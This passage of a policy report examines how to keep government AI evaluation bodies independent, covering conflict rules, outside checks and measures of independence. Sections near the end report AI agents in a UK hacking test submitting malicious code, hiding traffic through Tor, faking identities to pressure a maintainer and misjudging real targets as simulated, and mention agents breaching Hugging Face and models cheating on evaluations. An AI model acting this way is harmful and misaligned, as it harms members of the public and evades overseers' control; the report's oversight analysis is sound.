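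Such rules reduce the expertise a body can use. Suppose five of its staff know how to test safeguards, and two of them came from the company whose model the body is about to test. If both withdraw, the team loses 40% of its members, and they are the ones who know the company's systems best. Someone who stays for three years and withdraws for the first year loses a third of the time they could have spent on that company's models.

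A former employee of a company can withdraw from decisions about it without withdrawing from all contact. This lets the evaluation body keep most of the person's knowledge while removing most of their influence. For example, they could explain in writing how the company's filters work, with the note kept on file, while others choose the tests, score them and write the report.

Evaluators should sell their shares in every company the body tests. Withdrawing from one company's tests is not enough, because an evaluator who owns part of that company benefits both from a good report on its model and from a bad report on a rival's. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell, so anyone who can't do so within, say, six months should work on research or tools and take no part in evaluations.

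Rules for departing evaluators matter most before they resign. Evaluators should report job talks with a company on the day the talks start and immediately stop work on its models. After leaving, those who led tests could take six months' paid leave before joining a company they had evaluated. At the $195,200 salary used in IFP's cost model, each leave would cost about $98,000. Ten in a year would take almost a tenth of a $10 million budget but little more than 1% of an $84 million one. A long unpaid ban would be cheaper, but many specialists would refuse to join on those terms.

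Politicians can also misuse conflict-of-interest rules. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. cited conflicts when he dismissed the whole vaccine committee, and officials reportedly dropped Collin Burns from the US centre because of ties to Anthropic. The rules should therefore state in advance what each kind of tie requires, and an ethics officer whom the minister can't dismiss should apply them. Someone who recently worked at a company, for example, would usually stay out of decisions about that company's models for a year, and the minister couldn't use the past job as grounds for removing them.

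## Arranging checks from outside the body

An ethics officer, a publication timetable and a guaranteed budget all protect a finding while it is still inside the evaluation body. If these protections fail, outsiders can obtain the suppressed finding through documents or a witness, or they can test the model again if they have access to it. If an official cancelled the test before it began, there is no finding to obtain, so outsiders would have to test the model themselves.

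| Outside check | What it can obtain | Who can disable it |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative committee | Documents and testimony, by subpoena in the US | The majority party, or an executive that refuses |
| Legislature's audit office | Departments' records | The legislature, through the budget |
| Inspector general | All records of one department | The president, by dismissal |
| Court | Existing records that no exemption covers | An agency that classifies the records or delays |
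| Whistleblower | Whatever they saw at work | Superiors and prosecutors |
| Foreign evaluator | Models, by agreement or, in the EU, by law | The company or its home government |
| Private evaluator | Whatever the company agrees to show | The company |
| Auditor required by law | The company's records, and sometimes its models | Whoever licenses or pays the auditor |

### Questions from Congress

A congressional committee can subpoena documents and witnesses, but the majority party decides whether it does. In the summer of 2026 most of the legislators asking about the government's AI testing were Democrats, who were in the minority in both chambers.

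On 4 August a group of Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked the White House to explain how it was assessing frontier models, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026). Six days later Representative Greg Casar sent letters about recent security incidents. The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* counted 23 questions in two of the letters. A third asked the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, for public hearings with AI companies' chief executives. Casar complained in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had supplied only part of what the letters asked for.

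In a letter on 13 August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, asked the most direct questions about the missing reports. Khanna asked the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to justify the departures of Collin Burns and Chris Fall, the removal of the page on testing agreements, and the reported block on the US centre's assessments of models. Khanna also asked whether the centre would test future Chinese models for propaganda, because it had reportedly stopped publishing such results, and set a deadline of 1 September. The letter treats Fall's departure as an ouster, but the public record shows only a resignation.

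None of these letters had legal force. That same month, House Science Committee Democrats (2026) admitted in a letter to Michael Kratsios about research funding that, as members of the minority, they "lack the ability to compel" testimony.

That is about to change. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reported that at a hearing on 2 December, after the midterm elections, House Democrats promised investigations starting in January. But they spoke mainly about how AI companies secure their own systems. Members investigating the companies would not necessarily ask the Commerce Department for the June directive on publication, or for a list of the evaluations the centre has finished since. The executive can also resist a subpoena for a long time. The House subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he did not testify until June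 2021.

An act could make this check less dependent on elections by giving the senior opposition member of a committee the same right to documents as the chair. A similar US law from 1928 lets any seven members of the House Oversight Committee request information from an agency. The courts have not settled whether those members can enforce a request.

### Auditors and inspectors general

The GAO, Congress's audit office, can demand an agency's records and sue if the agency refuses. In 2002 it sued Vice President Dick Cheney for records of who had advised a White House energy task force. A judge dismissed the case, and the GAO did not appeal. Congress strengthened the GAO's right to sue in 2017. The GAO also accepts requests from senior members of the minority party, so legislators who can't issue a subpoena can still start an audit. Its weak point is its budget, which a House committee proposed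 cutting by about half in 2025, although Congress did not do so.

Britain's National Audit Office has a similar right to see departments' documents, and only a vote of both Houses of Parliament can remove its head. It is not allowed to question the merits of government policy, but it could compare the evaluations the UK institute has finished with those it has published without doing so.

An American inspector general has a right to see all the records of the department they oversee, and can subpoena documents from outsiders. The Commerce Department's inspector general could therefore ask for the successive drafts of any report by the US centre, as the office did in effect with the statement about Hurricane Dorian. But the White House has no inspector general. When someone asks the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, as ABC News described, some of the decision-making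 moves outside the department whose records the inspector can search.

President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. Their offices stayed open and their career auditors kept working, but the dismissals showed the remaining inspectors that the legal requirement of 30 days' notice would not protect them. That October, the White House budget office withheld money from the inspectors' joint council, and several inspectors' websites and hotlines went offline. Because the executive can shut down such hotlines, an AI evaluation act should also let staff report pressure from the executive to the legislature's auditors.

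### The lawsuit over the testing framework

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) entitles anyone to federal records unless one of nine exemptions applies. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, used the act to request the White House's unpublished framework for testing AI models. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) had reported that only the participating companies would get the details.

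Protect Democracy requested records from four agencies on 7 August. According to its *Complaint* (2026), the Office of the National Cyber Director replied ten days later that it would need more than 20 days because it had few staff to search the records, and two other agencies did not reply in time. The group sued on 1 September. It argued that Congress can't oversee a programme whose terms it has never seen, that courts can't review an action they can't identify, and that the records would lose their value within weeks because companies kept releasing new models.

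Slow replies alone are weak evidence of suppression, because the administration's critics were not the only ones the cyber office kept waiting. America First Legal, a conservative group, had sued the head of the same office in February over another request (*Complaint*, 2026).

The White House science office responded quickly to the suit, producing 132 pages by mid-September, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found them almost entirely redacted. The two sides then reached an agreement, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record, including the text of the framework and the legal authority for it. But on 30 October the government refused to release the main documents, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. Agreements in such cases usually settle what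 agencies will search for and when they will answer, but leave them free to claim exemptions, so the refusal may not have violated the agreement.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that came with the refusal. It lists 30 records totalling 60 pages, all withheld in full:

- **The framework itself**, a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the exemption for internal deliberations and legal advice.
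- **A draft executive order** from May, which the government identified as the record about its legal authority.
- **28 messages to AI companies**, naming the "trusted partners" that could use a model before its release. The government said that it had drawn the names from companies' confidential customer lists.

The last claim is plausible, since a company may have good reason to keep its customers secret. The claims about the framework are harder to accept. The national-security exemption covers only properly classified information, and a White House official had reportedly acknowledged in August that the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified it later, which American rules allow even after someone has requested a document, if a senior official approves. The Freedom of the Press Foundation notes that critics call the exemption for deliberations the "withhold it because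 you want to" exemption. It is meant to protect advice given before a decision, but this framework was finished, and the government had gone over it with companies.

A judge can review these claims. According to a federal court opinion published on GovInfo, the court considers the refusal afresh, the agency has to justify it, and the court can order the agency to release the records. In practice, judges usually defer to the government on what is secret. By 6 November, three months and several model releases after the request, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling.

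Even so, the suit forced the government to list each record it was withholding, which showed the public that the framework existed as a finished seven-page text. A similar request for every evaluation the US centre has completed since June could force the Commerce Department to reveal how many there are and when staff finished them, even if it released none. The request would not reveal tests that nobody ran, and it might miss records held only by the National Security Council, which the courts have placed outside FOIA. Moving the centre's work closer to the White House could therefore weaken this check too.

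### Whistleblowers

Whistleblowers need no power to obtain documents they have already seen. In 2004 David Graham, a scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration, told a Senate committee that his superiors had pressed for softer conclusions in a study of the painkiller Vioxx, which the manufacturer had already withdrawn. Graham estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the US. The agency disputed his account and said he had bypassed its normal review. But the senators could question both sides in public, and Graham kept his job. The committee's chair, Charles Grassley, was a Republican investigating a Republican administration, so a majority sometimes uses its powers against its own side.

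An AI evaluator would take greater legal risks than Graham did. American law protects federal employees who disclose a specific danger to public safety, even to a journalist, unless the information is classified or another law forbids its release. Evaluators of unreleased models handle both classified material and companies' trade secrets, and a federal employee who discloses trade secrets without authority commits a crime. Evaluators can take classified evidence to an inspector general, the Office of Special Counsel or Congress, but the president has dismissed many inspectors general, and in February 2025 he dismissed the special counsel, Hampton Dellinger. British law protects employees who report wrongdoing, but not if the disclosure itself is an offence, as it may be under the Official Secrets Act.

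The safest way for an evaluator to disclose a document is to give it to a named person outside the executive who is cleared to read everything, such as an official of the legislature's audit office. The law should state that doing so is never an offence. That person could check whether a finished report exists and tell the committee, without publishing how an attack works.

Company staff could also reveal a hidden finding, because evaluators normally share their results with the developer. But most whistleblower laws for company employees protect reports to public authorities, so they help much less if an employee thinks a public authority is hiding the finding.

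### Boards that investigate after an incident

The Cyber Safety Review Board was the closest American equivalent to an accident investigator for computer systems. President Biden created it by executive order in 2021, inside the Department of Homeland Security, with members from government and industry. It had no subpoena power, but in 2024 it found that a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service "was preventable and should never have occurred" and called the company's security culture inadequate.

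In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended the membership of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, and said it was eliminating a misuse of resources. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies, and it never published a report. Because the order covered every committee, it is poor evidence that anyone wanted to stop this inquiry, but it stopped the inquiry all the same. A memo was enough because Congress had not established the board by law.

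Two bills proposed in the autumn of 2026 would give outside checks a firmer basis. The first, from the Democratic senator Ed Markey, would create a board to investigate hacks by AI agents. The president would appoint its five members to five-year terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than three could come from one party (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). They could subpoena witnesses and examine near misses and gaps in federal oversight. The second, a bipartisan bill, would create a cyber and AI review board and add safeguards for the AI agents that federal agencies use. DiMolfetta (2026) reported it on 18 November, after a run of technology outages, in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*.

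After a serious incident, such a board could investigate what the evaluators had known about the model, but it would not repeat their tests. An official considering suppressing a result might hesitate if investigators with a subpoena could find it a year later. Creating the board by statute would make it harder for a department to abolish, but after *Trump v. Slaughter* it might not stop the president from dismissing the members.

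### Foreign and private evaluators

A foreign evaluation body can't obtain a report that another government has suppressed, but it can run its own test. In July 2026 the UK institute and the US centre jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. NIST published the preliminary results a month after officials had reportedly halted the centre's reports. The UK institute's involvement may have made the results harder to withhold. But a warning about a Chinese model was also convenient for the US government, so the case does not show that a joint report on an American model would have been published.

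A joint report can be easier to suppress, because either government can refuse to sign it. Partner bodies should therefore exchange raw results as soon as a test ends, and agree that each may publish its own account if the other has not replied within, say, 30 days. That agreement would not restore lost access to a model. The UK institute found in September that a foreign evaluator of American models depends on American goodwill. The EU AI Office is an exception because it can compel access.

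Private evaluators can publish quickly when a company cooperates. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups, to examine how its AI agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, they published within about six weeks, on the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report. They used about 1,300 agent transcripts to reconstruct how some 700 agents had joined the attack. But companies control the scope, terms and timing of such work, according to the article on Markey's bill. A private group can investigate one incident thoroughly because the company wants the investigation to be public, then get no access to the next. Private evaluators are therefore a good second source when a government suppresses a finding that the company would not mind publishing, but a poor one if the company also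 wants it suppressed.

### Auditors required by law

A law can require AI developers to hire an auditor instead of leaving the choice to them. Illinois was the first US state to pass such a law. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

The FRONTIER Act would do something similar for the whole country. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that increase with the developer's size and include audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* explains that the bill turns one part of the earlier Great American AI Act draft into legislation. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the draft, from June, would have applied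 to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Under both texts, the Commerce Department would license auditors.

Such an audit can only partly replace a suppressed evaluation. Under the June draft, auditors would check whether a company met the act's transparency requirements. A company could pass by accurately publishing a weak safety plan, even if no one had tested whether its model can break into a network.

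Licensing can also pass political pressure on to auditors, even if no official mentions a particular audit. If licences come up for renewal every two years, a firm that has just published an embarrassing report about a favoured developer may worry that its licence won't be renewed, and a firm hoping for its first licence may withhold criticism.

Financial auditing is one comparison. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron fraud, registers and inspects the firms that audit companies on the American stock market. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2010, the government's securities regulator has been able to dismiss the board's members at will. New leadership at the regulator removed the board's chair in 2021, under President Biden, and reportedly asked another to resign in 2025, under President Trump. There is no sign that either change altered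 the audit of a particular company, but the board oversees many hundreds of firms, and a president seldom cares about any one audit. AI would have perhaps five developers and as few auditors, so every licence could matter politically.

The company's money is a second source of pressure, and there is good experimental evidence on how to reduce it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and three other economists tested a system in which a lottery assigned the auditors, a central fund paid them, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit. Pollution readings are simpler than AI evaluations, so the effect on AI auditors might be smaller.

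An AI law could use the same lottery and central fund. To protect auditors from the licensor, it should grant licences of about six years on published criteria, let only a court revoke a licence early, and accept auditors approved by another jurisdiction. The last rule works only if other jurisdictions keep approving auditors. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want uniform national standards instead of differing state rules, so their bill could replace Illinois's audits with audits by federally licensed firms. A separate check would then depend on the Commerce Department.

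### When every evaluator is silent at once

Suppose three evaluators each find that a model is dangerous, and pressure has a 30% chance of silencing each one. If the pressures are unrelated, the chance that all three stay silent is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

Now suppose that a shared cause, such as an order from one government, silences all three evaluators 20% of the time. The rest of the time, each has a 12.5% chance of being silenced, independently of the others. Each evaluator is still silent in 30% of cases (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125), so someone who studied them one at a time would notice no difference. But the chance that all three are silent is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³, or about 20%, more than seven times as high as it would be without the shared cause.

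| Evaluators | Chance that all are silent |
|---|---|
| Three with unrelated pressures | 2.7% |
| Three with a shared cause | 20.2% |
| Four with a shared cause | 20.0% |
| Two with a shared cause and one unconnected | 6.4% |

Adding a fourth evaluator exposed to the same cause hardly helps, because the risk that all of them stay silent can't fall below 20%. Replacing one of the three with an unconnected evaluator that is silent just as often cuts the risk to 6.4%. Even if the unconnected evaluator were silent 60% of the time, the risk would fall to about 13%. The percentages are invented, but the pattern holds whenever a shared cause accounts for much of the silence.

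The dependencies that a country's evaluators share matter more than the number of evaluators. The US centre, the classified testing programme and any auditors licensed by the Commerce Department all depend on the same president. The UK institute and METR do not, but both rely on the same few companies for access, and those companies may prefer not to offend the US government. Two university teams would also be exposed to the same pressure if one foundation funded both. The EU AI Office has a legal right to access and its own budget, so it shares the fewest dependencies with the other existing bodies, although a trade dispute with the US could still affect it.

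Someone choosing a second evaluator should list the events that could silence the first, such as a dismissal, a budget cut or a withdrawn access agreement, and pick an evaluator that could keep working through most of them. It also helps if the second evaluator designs some of its own tests. Many evaluators use the UK institute's Inspect software, which makes results easier to compare. But if they also copy one another's tasks and token limits, they can all miss the same danger, even without political pressure.

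## Testing whether a body is independent in practice

An outside check works best for someone who already suspects that a particular finding is missing. A legislator or hospital deciding how far to trust an evaluation body usually has no such suspicion and must judge by the body's general record. Research on the same problem with central banks and regulators suggests that the law alone is a poor guide to how independent a body is in practice.

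### Central banks

Politicians tend to want cheap credit before an election, while a central bank is supposed to keep prices stable, so high inflation is a rough sign that the politicians are getting their way. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) covers up to 72 countries, 21 industrial and 51 developing, between 1950 and 1989. It scores each bank's law from 0 to 1 on 16 points, such as the length of the governor's term, who may dismiss the governor, and how much the bank may lend to the government. It also counts how often the governor changed.

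The two groups of countries had similar median legal scores in the 1980s, 0.33 and 0.34, but they replaced their central bank governors at very different rates. No industrial country changed its governor more than once every five years on average, but more than half of the developing countries did. Argentine law gave the governor a four-year term, but governors traditionally offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed, and they lasted about 13 months on average.

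In industrial countries, stronger legal protection of the central bank's independence went with lower inflation. In developing countries, legal protection had no measurable effect, but frequent changes of central bank governor went with much higher inflation. The researchers measured inflation as the share of its value that money loses in a year, D = π/(1 + π), where π is the inflation rate. One more change of governor a year in developing countries went with a D that was 0.28 higher. For example, a developing country that changes its governor every five years and has 11% inflation has a D of about 0.10. A similar country that changes its governor every two years has 0.3 more changes a year, so its expected D is 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.28 = 0.184, which means inflation of about 23%.

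Turnover among central bank governors predicted inflation better than the law did, probably because laws cannot anticipate every dispute and governments often ignore even the clear parts. A governor whom ministers can easily replace has a reason to obey them, and each replacement lets ministers choose someone more obliging. Cukierman and colleagues thought turnover probably began to threaten independence at between 0.2 and 0.25 changes a year. Elections usually come at least four years apart, so when turnover is above that range, governors usually serve for less time than the governments they deal with.

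Low turnover among central bank governors is weak evidence of independence, because an obedient governor may stay for decades. Iceland changed its governor only once in 29 years and had the highest inflation of any industrial country in the study.

It is also hard to tell cause from effect, since a governor can lose the job because of high inflation. Cukierman and colleagues found that high turnover in one decade predicted high inflation in the next, but also that high inflation predicted later turnover. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* describes the possibility that countries that already want stable prices create independent central banks, in which case that preference would explain both the law and the low inflation. Economists who reexamined the 1992 data found a "puzzlingly weak or non-existent relationship" between independence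 and inflation, according to VoxEU's *Central bank independence and transparency not just cheap talk part 2*.

In the 1992 study, limits on lending to the government accounted for the whole effect of the legal score in industrial countries. The rules on appointing and dismissing the governor added nothing measurable. This is only weak evidence, because the sample was small and governors in those countries seldom changed, but it suggests that a law that bans a specific act can do more than one that makes a general promise of independence. For an AI evaluation body, the nearest equivalents to the lending limits are a ban on ministers editing reports and a publication date fixed in advance.

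### Regulators and statistical offices

The evidence on regulators is weaker, but it points in a similar direction. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) compared the formal independence of 16 European regulators with their independence in practice, using data from Maggetti's earlier work. Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority were more independent in practice than on paper, while Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms regulator were less so. Across all 16, formal independence explained about 5% of the variation in practical independence. But 16 cases are too few to show that formal independence makes no difference. The estimated slope was 0.37 with a standard error of 0.43, which is compatible with both no link and a one-for-one link.

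*Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012) studied a much larger sample of 87 regulators in 17 Western European countries, with 321 chief executives. It combined the turnover rate with a measure of timing, the share of changes of government that were followed by a change of chief executive within six months. Regulators with stronger legal protection were more independent in practice, but the effect was modest. The country's overall rule of law mattered about twice as much. The paper calculated that to make Greece's financial regulator as independent as Germany's, Greece would have to become as law-abiding as Norway and also give the regulator almost the strongest legal protection in the sample.

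This result is fragile. The simple correlation between formal and practical independence was just 0.03, and the link appeared only after Hanretty and Koop allowed for differences between countries, such as the rule of law. When they extended the six-month window to nine or twelve months, the evidence for the link weakened.

The correlation may be missing because governments write the strongest protections where regulators most need them. Gilardi and Maggetti report that regulators had more formal independence in countries where political uncertainty was high and where few other parties could block a change of policy. Protections could then work well even if the protected agencies look no better than the rest, just as people who take a useful medicine are often sicker than people who don't.

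Independence may also fail to improve results. LSE's *Delegating political powers to regulatory agencies does not guarantee better policy enforcement* (2015) summarises a study of European competition authorities, which found that their legal independence had no significant effect on inflation or foreign investment. The study's author accepted that independence in practice might have mattered instead.

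Comparable research on statistical offices is scarce, partly because outsiders can seldom check a national statistic. In 2022 the economist Luis Martínez checked countries' official growth figures against satellite measurements of their lights at night, and estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%. His study compared political systems rather than the laws that protect statisticians, but it shows how useful an outside measurement can be. For AI, a second evaluator can provide one by testing the same model.

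### Tests an outsider can run

Someone judging an AI evaluation body therefore needs evidence of what it does. Gilardi and Maggetti's indicators include how often officials meet politicians and how much politicians influence an agency's budget and internal organisation. Assessing these mostly requires inside knowledge, but six other tests require little more than dates and documents.

The most direct test is the share of completed evaluations that the body publishes, calculated separately for reassuring and alarming results. Suppose a body completes 40 evaluations, of which 34 are reassuring and 6 are alarming. If it publishes all the reassuring ones and two of the alarming ones, its overall share is 90%, but it has published only a third of the alarming results. An honest body may still have a low share if it does a lot of secret work. A body can also inflate its share by calling an awkward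 evaluation "ongoing" for a year, so the calculation should include every evaluation it has started.

The delay between completing an evaluation and releasing the report is easy to measure, but the average is misleading if it leaves out unpublished reports. If a body published three reports after 30, 40 and 50 days, its average delay is 40 days. But if two more reports have been waiting for 300 days, the average across all five is already 144 days. Delays are more suspicious when alarming reports take longer than reassuring ones, though companies sometimes need the extra time to fix a flaw. A body can also make the delay look shorter by treating an evaluation as complete only when the body's head signs the report. Measuring from the last test run helps prevent this because that date is harder to manipulate.

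Comparing the staff draft with the final text can reveal whether political pressure reshaped a finding. A reader marks each change of substance as strengthening or softening the finding. If 18 of 20 changes soften it, chance is a poor explanation, but careful scientific reviewers also tend to soften claims. To help distinguish pressure from caution, the reader can compare these edits with those made to a report on a company in which the government has no particular interest. Outsiders usually need a leak, an auditor or a records request to see the drafts. Officials can defeat the test by giving their comments over the phone, and staff can defeat it unintentionally by softening the first draft themselves.

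**Turnover and vacancies at the top** can be measured with only a list of names and dates. Departures soon after a change of government deserve the most attention, although people also leave for better pay. Low turnover can also mislead, because a minister can leave an obedient acting head in place for years. The assessment should therefore count acting heads separately, along with the number of days without a permanent head.

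A single unexplained resignation is weak evidence of political pressure, because nobody has to give a reason for leaving and many people give a polite one. Several resignations in the weeks after a disputed decision are more worrying. A government can hide this pattern by offering departing staff other posts or asking them to sign confidentiality agreements. The legislature's audit office could reduce this problem by interviewing everyone who leaves a senior technical job.

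The last test is whether any finding has gone against the government's stated interest. It is the hardest to fake, because publishing such a finding does the government some harm. The Bureau of Labor Statistics passed it in August 2026, when it published large downward revisions a year after its head was fired over similar ones. But governments have several interests at once, and a critic can nearly always find one that a report served. The outsider should therefore use ministers' speeches to write down what the government wanted before reading the findings. A body can still game the test by publishing a mildly embarrassing finding and withholding a serious one, and a lack of awkward findings may just mean that there was no bad news.

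### Counting the US centre's directors

| Head of the US centre | Status | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director | February 2025 |
| Unclear | Unclear | By April 2026 |
| Collin Burns | Chosen as director | April 2026, within days |
| Chris Fall | Director | 20 July 2026 |
| Arvind Raman | Acting head | Still in post on 8 November 2026 |

There were three departures in the 1.85 years from 1 January 2025 to 8 November 2026, the date of the ABC News story on the centre, which is a rate of 1.6 a year. If Burns never took office, there were two, or 1.1 a year. Both rates are higher than that of Argentina's central bank, and they may be too low, because it is unclear who led the centre for more than a year after Kelly left.

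The short period makes these figures look worse than they are. One departure in 1.85 years gives a rate of 0.5, twice the threshold for central banks, while two departures in ten years would be normal. Kelly left the month after a new president took office. Hanretty and Koop's measure would pick up this kind of timing, but one case cannot show a pattern. The reasons for the 2026 departures are disputed or unknown.

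The centre had gone 111 days without a permanent head by 8 November, which is firmer evidence. Raman is the only acting head in the count whose name is clear. Economists who count central bank governors often leave out acting ones, and that method would make the centre look stable after July.

### An awkward report from the UK institute

On 28 July 2026 the UK institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They found that an AI agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project, and they stopped every run within about an hour. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had run the hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In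 the worst case, an agent created fake identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to accept its code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real harm.

The institute admitted several mistakes. It had deliberately given the agents open internet access and had not reconsidered that risk quickly enough as models improved. It had no system for monitoring tests as they ran, and the agents' behaviour continued from 25 July until the alert three days later. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable without going beyond its intended scope.

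The institute published all this on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That was a week after the discovery and within weeks of a new prime minister taking office, when ministers were unlikely to welcome news that a government laboratory's test had targeted members of the public. The institute did well on two tests of independence, because it published promptly and reported findings that went against the government's interest.

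But hiding the incident would have been difficult. The institute had to warn the affected parties, including GitHub, where the agent had posted its code. It was also investigating with Anthropic and OpenAI, and a member of the public had already become suspicious of the code and opened it in a secure environment. When that many outsiders know, prompt disclosure is also the best way to limit embarrassment. Publishing the report is therefore weaker evidence of independence than publishing an equally awkward finding known only to the institute and its minister would be.

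Some of the wording also favours the institute. It wrote that it exists to uncover such behaviour, "surfacing it in a controlled evaluation", although its own account shows it did not fully control this one. Readers can notice the mismatch because the institute published the details and a technical report, but they cannot tell whether a minister or adviser saw the draft or asked for changes.

The institute kept investigating the incident after August. Its researchers recreated the test in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies'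 models. Anthropic published its own analysis on the same day, 23 October. Its count of nine Mythos 5 runs with unauthorised actions is consistent with the institute's total of ten runs.

The institute had also said publicly that it intended to have METR review the incident independently. It is unclear whether METR has completed that review. Outsiders can use a public promise like this as another test, because they could easily notice if the review was missing.

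### The three bodies compared

In this table, "unknown" is not a bad mark. It means only that the evidence is missing.

| Test | US centre | UK institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of completed evaluations published | Unknown, but most reports on particular models stopped in June 2026 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Delay from completion to release | Unknown | One week for the incident report, otherwise unknown | Unknown |
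| Changes between staff draft and final text | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Permanent heads who have left since January 2025 | At least two, or three with Burns | At least one | Unknown |
| Time without a permanent head | At least 111 days | Unknown | Unknown |
| Unexplained resignations at the top | At least one, Fall's | Unknown | Unknown |
| Findings against the government's interest | Mild ones, on the price and progress of Chinese models | The incident report | Unknown |

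The US centre has the worse record on leadership. Its mild findings against the government's interest are some evidence of independence, but they concerned Chinese models, as did the joint assessment of Kimi K3. According to AISI's publication list (2026), that assessment showed that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models in hacking, a result the US government would have welcomed.

The same list is somewhat better evidence that the UK institute is independent of companies than that it is independent of ministers. On 28 September, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. Publishing that finding was a risk because the institute depends on OpenAI's goodwill for access. In July, it reported that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations, which makes its own published scores harder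 to interpret. Neither finding clearly damaged the government.

The list names Adam Beaumont as the institute's director in December 2025, but Henry de Zoete held the post by September 2026. Andy Burnham became prime minister between those dates. The change of director would count against the institute on Hanretty and Koop's timing measure if it came after Burnham took office, but not if it came before.

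The EU AI Office's column would be short even with complete information, because its enforcement powers date only from August 2026. A single request to each of the three bodies could fill the first two rows. It would ask for a list of evaluations started since January 2025, with the date of the last test run, the date of publication and whether the result was alarming. The body could leave out secret model names. If it refused to give even these dates, that would be a reason to rely less on its published reports, though it would not prove political pressure.
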